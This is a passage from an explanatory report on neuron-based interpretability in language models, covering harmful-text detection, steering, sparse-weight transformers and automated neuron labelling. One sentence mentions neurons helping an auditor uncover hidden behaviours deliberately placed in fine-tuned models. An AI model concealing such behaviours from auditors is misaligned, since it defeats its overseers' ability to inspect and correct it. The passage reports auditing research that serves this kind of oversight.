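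Neurons have worked fairly well so far in practical uses that don't require a complete explanation of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons to detect harmful text without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than trained classifiers. Neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

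### Training a model to be easier to explain

Researchers can also change the model to make its neurons easier to explain. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published small transformers trained with most of their weights set to zero. For simple tasks in Python code, they removed as much of each model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss.

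Making the weights sparser gave simpler circuits but a less capable model. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, so among equally capable sparse models, the larger ones had smaller circuits. This is the opposite of the usual worry about scale, but it held only for small models. The researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same capability.

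The neurons of these models also seem easier to label automatically. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a test on a 12-layer version with 4,096 neurons per layer. An AI system wrote a hypothesis about what each selected neuron detects, then wrote texts that should and shouldn't activate it. The hypotheses were right only about 75% of the time, even though the model was built to be understood.
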